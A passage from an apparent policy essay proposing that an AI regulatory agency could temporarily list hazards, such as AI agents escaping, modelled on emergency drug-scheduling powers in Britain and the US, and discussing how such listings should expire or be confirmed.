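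Drug law offers a tested method for urgent cases. Chemists can produce a new drug faster than a legislature can ban it, and since 2011 British ministers have been able to ban one for up to a year. A temporary ban takes effect at once but lapses after 40 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve it. Ministers first used the power in 2012 on methoxetamine, a substitute for ketamine, and a permanent ban followed within a year. The US attorney general can likewise restrict a drug temporarily, after 30 days' notice, to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety". The Supreme Court unanimously upheld this delegation of power in *Touby v. United States* (1991).

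An AI agency with the power to add hazards temporarily could list the escape of AI agents as a hazard for two years while it prepared an ordinary rule. Developers would have to start collecting evidence immediately, but a mistaken addition would expire on its own. Congress could provide that a temporary addition ends after the two years unless Congress passes a law to keep it. It can't let one chamber cancel an agency's decision, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that this requires a bill passed by both chambers and sent to the president, who can veto it.

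Requiring Congress to approve each hazard the agency adds within two years would give elected politicians the final word, but if the Senate stalled, a hazard would drop off the list without anyone having decided that it was safe to ignore. A better rule would let the agency keep the hazard after two years if it had finished the ordinary procedure, which includes taking public comments and giving reasons that a court could review. Congress could still pass a law to remove it. Hazards that Congress had named itself shouldn't expire at all. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's decision to let its aircraft requirement lapse shows how an expiry date can become a way to drop a precaution.
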